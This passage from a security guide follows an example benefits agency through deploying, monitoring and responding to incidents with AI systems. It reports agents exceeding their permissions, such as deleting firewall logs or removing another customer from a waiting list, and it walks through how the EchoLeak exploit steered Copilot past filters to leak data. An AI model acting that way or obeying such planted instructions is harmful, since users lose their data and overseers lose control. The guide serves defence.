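A model that passes goes into service in stages. For two days the new classifier ranks every claim without affecting any decision, and the team compares its rankings with the old classifier's. It then handles 500 randomly chosen claims a day for six days, while the team keeps the old weights ready so it can switch back quickly. If none of those 3,000 claims has a serious error, the upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary claims is about 0.1 per cent. Some errors will take weeks to surface through appeals, and an attacker can wait for the full release. The stages take eight days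 of each monthly cycle, so a longer trial would leave the agency running an older classifier for much of the month.

When the supplier changes the language model, the agency repeats every test of the assistant, including the five days of adaptive attack. Earlier results don't apply to the new version, even if it is better. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but not new attacks. The notice period in the contract leaves time for the retest. If the daily comparison of test documents reveals an unannounced change, the agency switches off the summaries, and caseworkers read the original documents until the new version has passed.

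## Securing the model in service, including agents

The example agency's assistant has passed its tests and is now in service. A caseworker opens a claim with ten documents attached, one of them a payslip, and asks for summaries. The agency has a control at each of the six points her request passes through before she acts on the answer.

### One request through the assistant

| Point | What happens | Control |
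|---|---|---|
| Login | The caseworker signs in | Multi-factor authentication that resists phishing |
| Gateway | An agency server checks her request and forwards it | Limits on requests and text; the supplier's access key stays here |
| Document retrieval | The document store releases the ten documents | Access only to the claim she has open |
| Model | The supplier's model summarises each document separately | Markers around the document text; no tools and no web access |
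| Output check | Ordinary code examines the summaries | Plain text only; a warning if an amount or date isn't in the document |
| Caseworker | She reads the summaries and decides the claim | She checks income and dates in the original |

After she signs in, her browser holds an access token, a small piece of data that proves who she is. (It is unrelated to the tokens a language model divides text into.) A thief who copies it can use the service in her name without her password. NIST and CISA have published final guidance on protecting access tokens from forgery, theft and misuse, according to *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026). The agency's access tokens expire after an hour and work only on the laptop that requested them.

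The control at the document store matters most. The gateway passes on the caseworker's identity and the claim number, and the document store checks both before releasing a file. If a hidden instruction makes the model request another claimant's file, the store blocks the request. If the agency had instead given the assistant an account that could read every claim and told the model to open only the right one, the store would have released the file.

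The output check can catch an income that the model invented, but not an omission or a real figure from the wrong month.

### Servers that bypass the gateway

These controls work only if every request goes through the gateway. Suppose a data scientist starts an inference server (the program that loads a model's weights and answers requests) to try the text-reading model on real letters, and leaves it open to the internet without a login. Strangers could then use the agency's computing power, query the model without limit, and perhaps read letters still in the server's memory.

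Help Net Security reports that CISA's November advice on automated attack tools begins with limiting and securing whatever is exposed to the internet. Florian Roth argues for going further, with what he calls "defensive minimalism". Organisations would have to justify every open port, plugin and long-lived password, and would withdraw some services entirely.

The example agency's inference servers have no public address, accept connections only from the gateway, and still require a login. Once a week, someone scans the agency's and the contractor's addresses from outside and checks the systems that respond against the inventory. Ireland's cyber security centre also recommends decoys, because the new attack tools currently operate quickly rather than stealthily and are likely to trigger them. A fake inference server is cheap to run, and any request to it deserves attention because it has no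 legitimate users.

### Copying a model through its answers

Microsoft's red team copied an internal model by querying it, as the threat modelling section described. The number of queries this takes depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose the agency's classifier simply multiplied 50 fields of a claim by 50 weights, added a constant and returned the exact score:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

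The formula has 51 unknown numbers, so an attacker who submits 51 well-chosen trial claims gets 51 equations and can solve them for every weight. A limit of 50 queries a day would only delay the attack until the next day.

If the classifier returns only "high" or "low", each answer gives at most one bit. Recovering 51 weights to ten bits each (about three decimal digits) then takes at least 510 queries, or 11 days at 50 a day, and probably many more in practice. A more complex classifier would take longer to copy, while a fraud ring that wanted only a rough copy would need fewer queries.

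The agency therefore shows caseworkers only the category and reserves exact scores for the test team. It also limits each account to 50 trial claims a day and looks for similar trial claims from different accounts, because an attacker could use several accounts to get around the limit. The system can still sort the caseworkers' queue by score, although the order reveals a little about the scores.

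The supplier is responsible for protecting the assistant's weights, but the agency wrote the system prompt, and users can sometimes get the model to repeat it. The prompt should therefore not contain passwords or details of how the agency detects fraud.

### Attacks on quotas and budgets

Suppliers usually charge for language models by the token. In October 2026 Canada's cyber security centre, with its counterparts in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. According to gHale's *How to Manage SI Tokens* (2026), the guidance tells organisations to prepare for denial-of-tokens attacks, which use up a quota so that legitimate users can't get answers, and denial-of-wallet attacks, which run up the bill.

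The example agency normally sends its supplier 200 million tokens a day, which costs $200. If its daily quota is 400 million, a fraud ring could use up the spare 200 million by filing 100 claims, each with 20 documents of 100,000 tokens, and the summaries would stop before the day's work was done. Without a quota the service would keep running, but 5,000 such claims would add $10,000 to the day's bill. A quota for the whole agency therefore protects the budget but makes it easier for an attacker to stop the service.

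A limit on each claim works better. A typical claim contains 20,000 tokens. If the gateway accepts at most 60,000 per claim, the attackers need to file more than 3,300 false claims in a day to exhaust the quota. That is about a third of the agency's normal intake, and staff would notice. Caseworkers read the rest of a longer file themselves. People with the longest files often have the most complicated illnesses, so the agency has to check that they don't wait longer for a decision.

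Agents make costs harder to predict because they often process earlier material again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, the total after n steps is:

tokens read = 2,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Ten steps take 110,000 tokens and twenty take 420,000, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the cost. An attacker can run up a large bill with one document that keeps an agent in a loop. A fixed limit on the number of steps prevents this. Caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, makes each step cheaper but doesn't end the loop.

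According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance proposes three priority tiers for when capacity runs short: cyber defence and incident response first, core business functions second, and routine work such as drafting emails last. The agency puts its summaries in the second tier. It also sends token counts to its security monitoring system, because an unusual spike may mean someone is extracting data.

Two of the other recommendations take more preparation than they may seem. The guidance suggests spreading work across several providers so that an organisation can switch during an outage, but the agency would have to test the second model as thoroughly as the first before switching to it. The guidance also advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks. If summaries save five minutes per claim, a day without them adds about 830 hours of reading, or a full day's work for some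 110 caseworkers. The agency doesn't have 110 spare caseworkers, so it decides in advance which claims to handle first.

Cutting token use too far creates its own risks. Tracey Hannan-Jones of the consultancy UBDS Digital warns in ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks* that shortening prompts can remove security instructions and data-handling rules. Tight limits may also push staff towards AI services that their employer hasn't approved. The agency therefore applies its limit only to the claimant's documents, not to the system prompt.

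### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

The agency's controls at the document store and the output check are based on the assumption that someone will eventually deceive the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, explains why this assumption is sensible.

Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into a form field, and a badly written program includes it in the command it sends to the database. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text separately.

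Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. David C says that marking data, training models to give instructions priority and detecting attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, though he recommends some of these methods to make attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

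His argument is about how current models work, and it doesn't rule out someone building a model that keeps instructions and data apart. He says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection. The adapted attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran against published defences (see the section on testing) support his view.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with special access that an outsider tricks into misusing it. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". At worst, then, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. Before connecting a tool to the assistant, the agency can ask what a hostile claimant could do with it. If the harm would be unacceptable and no other safeguard would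 prevent it, a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads a claimant's letter, it should not be able to access anything the claimant couldn't see herself.

The payslip makes the rule harder to follow because its author, the employer, has no right to see the claimant's medical letters. Under a strict reading, the model shouldn't process the payslip and the medical letters together, so the agency's assistant summarises each document in a separate request. An instruction hidden in the payslip can then distort the payslip's summary, but can't affect the other summaries or reveal what the other documents contain.

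The drawback is that the model can no longer detect when a payslip contradicts a bank statement. Ordinary code can compare the incomes in the two summaries, but it will miss less obvious contradictions. The agency doesn't use the model to merge the ten summaries, because a hostile instruction could survive in one of them and influence the merged version.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that searches a user's email and files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the user one email. The email looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. If the user later asked a question and Copilot retrieved the email, it could put confidential details in its answer in a form that the user's software automatically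 sent to the outsider, without the user clicking on anything.

The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. The researchers got past all three of Microsoft's relevant defences. A filter for hostile instructions missed the polite wording. Another control removed links from answers but didn't recognise every way of writing one. A list of approved web addresses included a Microsoft service that would forward requests to other sites.

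Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. Customers had used the product for about four months without knowing about a flaw that Microsoft knew about, though Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against them. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The disagreement made little practical difference to customers because they had no patch to install.

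Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production. That wording is a little strong for a demonstration with no known victims, but the demonstration did show that the attack worked on a widely used product. Reddy and Gujral also suggest that strictly separating outside text from internal documents could have blocked the attack. One of their methods is to put markers around the outside text and tell the model not to obey it. By David C's reasoning, this would make the attack harder but not impossible.

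The attack needed a hostile email, access to private files, a model that followed the email's instructions, and a way to send data out. The agency can't guarantee that its model will ignore instructions in an email, but it can block the way out. Its caseworkers' screen displays summaries as plain text and loads nothing from outside. This is more dependable than Microsoft's link filter because it doesn't have to recognise every way of writing a link.

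A plain-text screen would not have stopped a related flaw called ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August, with no sign of a public campaign against users. The data could leave from the supplier's servers, so the customer's logs might have held no record of it. For this reason, the example agency has its supplier turn off web access for the assistant's model.

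### The five-country guidance on agents

Unlike the agency's assistant, which only writes summaries, an agent could act on what it reads. On 1 May 2026 the cyber authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the 30-page *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which sorts the risks of agents into five classes. It was the first advice from these countries specifically on agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

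| Risk class | What goes wrong | What it could look like at the example agency |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An intruder who takes over the agent can read every claim |
| Design and configuration | The system is set up insecurely, or checks permissions only once | The agent can still open a claim after the caseworker has closed it |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to shorten the backlog marks unfinished claims as complete |
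| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a deadline and another puts it in a letter |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Three agents handled a letter, and the logs don't show which one added the error |

In one of the guidance's scenarios, an agent installs security updates and has permission to change files across the whole system. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. Training the model to refuse might help, but removing the agent's permission to delete logs would prevent the deletion however someone phrased the request.

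The scenarios are illustrations, and the guidance doesn't report how often such failures happen. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected its warnings to a reported incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. Limiting the agent's permissions to the user's own booking would have helped, but a defence against prompt injection wouldn't have, because no attacker was involved.

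The five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to extend an agent's access in stages, and to reduce it again after failures. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The guidance also suggests asking whether the organisation could simplify a repetitive task or stop doing it, which may be safer than giving it to an agent.

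Nearly every record in a benefits agency is sensitive, so a literal reading of "non-sensitive" would rule out most uses. The agency therefore looks for a task that needs as little of each record as possible.

### A permission list for an agent that drafts letters

The agency chooses letters that ask claimants for missing documents. A standard template covers most of them, so the agent drafts only the replies to claimants who have written in with a question or an explanation, such as that their employer has closed and can't issue a payslip. The agent needs the claimant's message and the list of missing documents, but not their medical letters.

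| Action | Permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claimant's latest message and the list of missing documents | Allowed for the open claim, for 15 minutes | The document store |
| Read medical letters or other claims | Refused | The document store |
| Copy from the library of approved paragraphs | Allowed, but the agent can't edit the library | File permissions |
| Save a draft | Allowed, up to three per claim | The letter system |
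| Choose the name or address on the letter | Refused | The letter system takes both from the claims database |
| Send a letter | Refused | The letter system accepts this command only from a caseworker's login |
| Change a claim, a deadline or a payment | Refused | The claims database |
| Use email or the web | Refused | The network |
| Change its own permissions or start another agent | Refused | The identity system |
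| Change or delete logs | Refused | The gateway writes them to a separate server |

None of these rules relies on the agent's instructions. The system prompt also tells the agent not to send letters, but this is only to avoid wasted attempts. The agent has its own account, so the logs distinguish its actions from the caseworker's, and the duty engineer can disable it without locking her out (the playbook section covers this). Repeated refusals in the logs may mean that someone is testing the limits, as the monitoring section explains.

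A hostile message from a claimant can still produce a bad draft, such as one that promises a payment, and the caseworker has to catch it. When she approves a draft, the letter system stores its hash and sends only that version, so nobody can change the letter between approval and dispatch.

Human approval is a weak control if people approve everything. To measure how many errors caseworkers catch, the test team adds 20 drafts with serious errors to their queue each month and makes sure none are sent out. If caseworkers approve six of the 20, they are catching about 70 per cent of such errors. The agency could then give them fewer drafts to check, or highlight every amount and date.

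### The case against tight limits

Security measures can make an agent less useful. One that can't send a letter, open a file or search the web may seem to offer little more than a template. Reddy and Gujral note that after EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, which means it might ignore relevant information. The five countries accept this kind of loss and want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

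Neither the five-country guidance nor David C measures how much such limits reduce the useful work an agent does. The reduction depends largely on how long it takes to check the agent's work compared with doing the work by hand. Suppose caseworkers write 1,000 of these letters a day at six minutes each, or 100 hours in total. If checking a draft takes a minute and a half, the agent saves 75 hours. Letting it send letters unchecked would save the other 25, so the limit reduces the possible time saved by a quarter.

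The caseworker might need five minutes to check a draft letter explaining why the agency refused a claim, because she has to reread the evidence. The agent would then save only a sixth of her time, and the critics would be largely right about that task. But an unnoticed error would also do the most harm in these letters.

The agency can replace these guesses with measurements. It could run the agent on 200 old cases, first with the permission list above and then with wider access in an isolated copy of the system. For each version, it would record how many drafts a caseworker accepts unchanged, how many minutes checking takes, and how many attacks succeed. If access to a claimant's earlier letters raised the share of drafts accepted unchanged from 60 to 62 per cent, the extra risk would probably not be worth it. A rise to 85 per cent would be a good reason to find a safe way to provide the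 letters.

Not every action needs strict limits. The guidance recommends classifying actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. Saving a draft, for example, needs no approval because a caseworker can delete it. An agent that reads only text written by the agency's own staff could have wider permissions than one that reads claimants' messages, provided nobody has pasted a claimant's words into the staff notes. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

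If the drafting agent does well for six months, the agency might let it send simple acknowledgements that contain no decision, amount or deadline. The agent would choose from approved paragraphs and the letter system would assemble them, so the agent couldn't add sentences of its own.

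## Monitoring, logging and preserving evidence

The example agency can tell whether its drafting agent has done well over six months only if it has recorded what the agent did. It needs similar records when something goes wrong. Suppose a claimant appeals in September against an April refusal. She had sent a medical letter about a disability, and the caseworker says the assistant's summary didn't mention it. The investigator has to find out whether the model left it out, someone tampered with the letter or the prompt, or the caseworker overlooked it.

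Ordinary security logs would show an authorised caseworker opening a claim and the gateway contacting the supplier, both of which happen thousands of times a day. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST workshop in May 2026 found that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

### What an investigator needs

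| Record | Entry for the April claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's version name, the settings and the hash of the system prompt | Had anything changed since the last test? |
| Input | The exact text sent to the model, or the means to rebuild it | What did the model read? |
| Retrieved documents | Ten file numbers, each with a hash | Is this the letter she sent? |
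| Output | The summary as the model wrote it and as the screen showed it | Did the model leave out the disability? |
| Tool calls | None for the assistant; for an agent, every call, including refused ones | What did it try to do? |
| Permissions | Access to this claim only, until 10.42 | What else could it have reached? |
| Human action | Summary opened at 10.31, original letter not opened, claim refused at 10.36 | Did anyone check the original? |

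These entries come from several systems, two of which belong to other companies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists such fragmented logs among the barriers to monitoring. The report, written for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. It collects the problems that practitioners describe but does not measure how common each one is.

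The example agency's gateway gives every request a number, and every system that handles the request records that number. The systems' clocks must also agree. If the document store's clock ran six minutes fast, the log would show the caseworker refusing the claim before anyone had retrieved the letter.

When the classifier scores a claim, the agency saves the claim's fields as they stood that day, the score and the hash of the model's weights. The hash identifies the signed record of the training run, which in turn identifies the training data. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) points out that things can go wrong when staff update data, retrain a model or respond to an earlier incident, so a log that starts when a model enters service may start too late.

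Organisations often discover that they don't have the logs they thought they had. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of LevelBlue, a security company that sells incident response, describes clients who reported after three days that they couldn't find their logs or had never stored them. Those clients may not be typical, but the mistake is easy to make with AI services because some don't record prompts until a customer turns that on. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* includes turning this on in its setup advice. Intruders can also turn logging off, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells investigators to check for this.

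Every night, the agency compares the number of documents the document store released to the assistant with the number the gateway logged. If the store released 100,000 and the gateway logged only 97,000, either the log is losing records or 3,000 documents bypassed the gateway. Once a quarter, someone also times how long it takes to assemble the full record of a decision made five months earlier.

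### Why an incident may not happen twice

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one of the likelier tokens partly at random, so the same medical letter can produce a summary that mentions the disability one day and omits it the next. Setting the randomness to zero reduces this variation but may not eliminate it, because small rounding differences between servers can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely, and that can change the rest of the summary.

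Suppose the model has a 1 in 20 chance of omitting the disability on each run. An investigator who runs the letter through it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no omission. She would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A few clean reruns are therefore poor evidence that the caseworker is wrong, and if the supplier has since retired April's version, she cannot settle the question by rerunning the letter.

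The agency has to save each summary when the model produces it, along with the model version, the randomness setting, the supplier's request number and, where the supplier offers one, the seed that determined the random choices. These records let an investigator test how often an error occurs, even if she can't reproduce the one that affected the claimant.

The classifier is much easier to replay. The same weights and the same claim give the same score, apart from rounding, so the agency needs to keep every month's weights for as long as claimants can appeal. At 50 megabytes a month, a year of weights takes up only 600 megabytes. The agency should keep the matching training sets for the same period. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access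 failed.

### Measuring drift

The appeal concerns one decision, but the agency also has to notice when thousands of decisions change together. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The data team sorts the classifier's scores into bins and compares each bin's share of claims today with its share in a baseline period:

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

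A bin adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if it grows or shrinks. Suppose 50 per cent of claims normally get low scores, 30 per cent middling scores and 20 per cent high scores, and the shares move to 40, 30 and 30 per cent:

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
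| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

The usual alarm threshold is 0.1, so this change would not trigger an alarm. But 1,000 more claims a day would get high scores, and caseworkers would probably complain about the extra reviews before the data team's software detected anything.

Slow tampering is even harder to see. If one percentage point of claims moves from low to high each month, and the data team compares each month with the one before, the PSI never reaches 0.001. It passes 0.1 in the thirteenth month if the team compares against a fixed baseline instead. A fraud ring can also keep the shares of high and low claims unchanged. If 100 of its claims move from high to low while 100 honest claims move the other way, the PSI is zero.

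The level of 0.1 is a rule of thumb that ignores the number of claims. With three bins and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 2 divided by the number of claims. For a day's 10,000 claims that is 0.0002, so a reading of 0.063 is very unlikely to be chance. For 20 claims from one landlord's tenants it is 0.1, so an alarm set at that level would produce frequent false alarms. The example agency sets its alarm at 0.02 for all claims together, which would catch the slow change in the sixth month. For small groups, it pools several months of claims. Harmless seasonal changes will also trigger the lower alarm, so someone has to investigate each alarm before the agency acts.

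With monthly retraining, scores can change because of new claims or a new classifier. To tell these causes apart, the data team runs the new classifier on a fixed set of old claims, then an old classifier on the new claims. A shift in the first test comes from the new weights and may be a sign of poisoned training data.

Neither test shows whether the scores are right. If fraudsters change their methods, the classifier can give the same shares of high and low scores as before but be wrong more often. To detect this, the agency needs the true outcomes of some claims, which Rao and colleagues report are often late, expensive or unavailable. The agency already gets some outcomes from its random sample of 100 low-ranked claims a day. If caseworkers normally find that 1 per cent of these are false, they find about 30 a month. A rise to 60 a month would be far outside normal variation, but a rise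 from one to two on a single day could easily be chance.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 daily documents is malicious, or ten a day. This count includes failed attacks, which the agency's threat table leaves out. A detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will catch about ten malicious documents a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 84 hours of staff time a day.

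Catching every malicious document would not reduce the 1,000 false alarms. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the agency would need to cut the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. A second detector could help if it made different mistakes from the first, but an unusual layout or a bad scan may well confuse both. The 99 per cent figure is also likely to fall once attackers adapt to the detector.

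A response that takes less staff time makes the false alarms tolerable. When the detector flags a document, the assistant withholds the summary and the caseworker reads the original. The agency estimates that a summary saves about half a minute per document, so 1,010 flagged documents add a little over eight hours of reading a day, spread across the whole staff. Investigators then look only at groups of alerts, such as 30 flagged payslips that name the same employer.

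The drafting agent's refused requests give a clearer signal. Some refusals are routine, such as those made after the 15 minutes allowed for a claim run out. But the agent has no reason to ask for medical letters, so several such refusals in an hour probably mean that it is following a hidden instruction or malfunctioning. The agency alerts its duty engineer to these and just counts the routine ones. NIST, NSA and CISA's October practices for AI developers also call for keeping rejected tool calls, according to National Law Review. A log of only successful actions would contain no trace of an attack that the controls stopped.

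Under the same practices, a monitor should treat the output of the model it watches as possibly hostile. If the agency used a language model to sort its alerts, an instruction to ignore the alert could pass from a payslip into the log and reach that model. CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, a guide for federal agencies released in August 2026, treats AI conclusions about logs as derived data, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Agencies should keep each conclusion linked to the original record, and a person should review any action with serious consequences.

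### The federal logging rules

After the SolarWinds attack, several agencies lacked the logs to investigate what had happened to them, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). OMB responded in August 2021 with memorandum M-21-31. For priority logs, it set baselines of 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage, as Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* describes. The memorandum also graded agencies from tier 0 to tier 3 and gave them until August 2023 to reach tier 3.

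Most agencies missed that deadline. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found 3 of 23 large civilian agencies at tier 3, 3 at tier 1 and 17 at tier 0, meaning those 17 had not fully met even the most critical requirements. The three that succeeded were the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, according to GovExec (2023). Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff and faced technical problems with logging. All 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open in May 2026 because the agencies hadn't provided enough evidence to close them. However, Federal News Network reports that agencies had made progress on log retention by then.

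OMB rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, after concluding that storing vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Its replacement, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The rule covers systems that contractors run for an agency, so it would apply to the example agency's training servers.

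Agencies' logging plans were due on 18 November 2026. Under the memorandum's timetable, agencies then have until about 18 December to reach the first of four maturity levels and until early July 2027 to reach the third. The memorandum's baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but its third level requires only three, and the fourth level, which requires six, has no initial deadline. An agency could therefore reach every level that has a deadline and still fall short of the baseline.

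The baseline covers who did what, which data they touched, and changes to permissions and equipment. It doesn't mention prompts, model versions or model outputs, so an agency could comply and still be unable to resolve the September appeal. Suppliers' default retention periods may also be too short. Microsoft recommends keeping AI logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days, with longer storage set separately. According to CISA, Microsoft also raised the default retention for its general audit logs from 90 to 180 days after working with federal agencies. A customer who needs a year of logs still has to arrange longer retention.

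NIST's general guide to logs, SP 800-92, dates from 2006. NIST released a draft revision in October 2023, but it covers only planning, not how to use the logs, and NIST's *Log Management* page lists it as still under revision after public comments. As part of its wider plans for AI incidents (see the playbook section), NIST may update or add to the guide to cover events in a model's life cycle, provenance and forensic evidence. MeriTalk notes that these plans have no deadlines. In the meantime, a contract can cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that includes a control on event logs. The certification body HITRUST uses that control as a source for its own logging requirement.

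### Evidence that is also personal data

The main reason to limit these records is the personal information in them. A year of prompts would be a second copy of about 36 million payslips, medical letters and other documents, in a place where security staff and contractors routinely search. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop identified this tension between preserving prompts for investigators and protecting the information in them. Storage space is a smaller concern, because the assistant processes about 200 million tokens a day, or roughly 800 megabytes of plain text, which comes to less than 300 gigabytes a year.

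Sharing logs makes the conflict worse. M-26-14 requires agencies to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a known or suspected compromise, as far as the law allows. Claimants sent their medical letters to get a benefit, and many would object if the FBI received them because an intruder had broken into a server.

Removing names from logs isn't enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of activity could help someone identify a system's users. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which software for finding personal details missed most of the sensitive material. Masking names can also destroy evidence, since an attacker could hide an instruction in the name field.

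The example agency's solution depends on what it can rebuild. The original documents are already in the document store, so the log needs only each file's number, the versions of the software that prepared the text, and a hash of the exact text sent. An investigator can assemble the text again and check that the hash matches. Nobody can reliably regenerate the model's summary, so the agency has to keep that. It divides the records as follows:

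| Part | Contents | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Times, accounts, request and file numbers, versions, hashes, refusals | The security team | One year, the first six months searchable at once |
| Sealed store | Summaries and drafts, encrypted with a separate key for each claim | Two officials together, who record the reason | One year, after which the agency destroys the key |
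| Case file | Copies of everything relevant to an open incident or appeal, including the full text of flagged documents | The investigators on that case | Until the case closes |

The agency replaces each claimant's number in the event log with a code. Analysts can see, for example, that 40 requests concerned the same person without learning who it was. A separate office holds the key that links codes to people. After an intrusion, the agency can give the FBI the event log the same day and have its lawyers consider any request for the sealed store.

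If staff delete a document or the agency loses an old version of the text-reading software, no one can reconstruct what the model read. The agency keeps old versions of that software for a year and suspends deletion of everything connected with an appeal or incident. Under the contract, the supplier deletes its copies of documents after 30 days. After that, only the agency's records show what the model read and wrote.

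The October practices add to the pressure to keep more, because they call for preserving model weights, training checkpoints and records of a model's reasoning as far as an investigation needs them. National Law Review advises organisations to work out before an incident how to reconcile such demands with their retention schedules, privacy duties and duties to preserve evidence for lawsuits. Old classifiers are the hardest case for the example agency. An investigator may need April's weights to explain an April decision, but those weights could reveal details of people whose files the agency has since deleted. The agency keeps the weights encrypted until the last appeal against a decision they influenced is over, and then destroys them.

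## Writing an incident response playbook for AI systems

Investigators can use the example agency's records to see what its systems did. When an alarm turns out to be real, the staff on duty have more urgent questions. A playbook sets out in advance who may switch the model off, how to handle the day's 10,000 claims without it, and whom the law requires staff to tell.

### The general guidance

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's standard reference on incident response. It uses the FISMA definition, under which an incident is an event that actually or imminently jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. The definition also covers violations of security law or policy.

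The 2012 revision described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review. According to Nelson and colleagues, this cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and most were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them. They arrange their advice under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself.

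The new revision gives few practical instructions because Nelson and colleagues concluded that methods change too often for NIST to maintain them in one static document. They recommend written procedures for the most common incidents, note that many organisations put these into playbooks, and refer readers to CISA for examples.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) set out how civilian federal agencies should respond to an incident. An agency declares the incident by reporting it to CISA, works out how far the intruder got, preserves evidence, and isolates the affected systems. It then removes every trace of the intruder, restores clean copies, and reviews what happened. CISA checks the agency's completed checklist before closing the case. The steps follow the 2012 revision of NIST's incident handling guide, which NIST has since replaced, but they still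 work for an intruder on a server.

CISA's federal incident response playbook covers less than an AI team might expect. It applies to confirmed malicious activity that is, or could still prove to be, a major incident, and it excludes incidents that seem to result from "unintentional behavior only". For example, it doesn't apply if a redesigned claim form makes the classifier misrank 10,000 claims.

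### What AI changes

| Phase | Intruder on an ordinary server | Poisoned classifier or deceived agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A strange login or program raises an alert | Every login may be authorised, and the first sign may be a pattern in decisions |
| Containment | Isolate the server | Withdraw the model, or the agent's access to other systems |
| Eradication | Rebuild the server from a clean copy | Correct the data as well, or retraining will bring the fault back |
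| Recovery | Restore the service | Restore the service and re-examine the decisions it influenced |

AI failures can be slow to detect and diagnose. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation for In-Q-Tel, advises that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because it can take weeks to find out why a system failed. The plan sets out what staff should do with the system during those weeks. Without one, an agency with a suspect classifier would have to either keep running it or do without a classifier.

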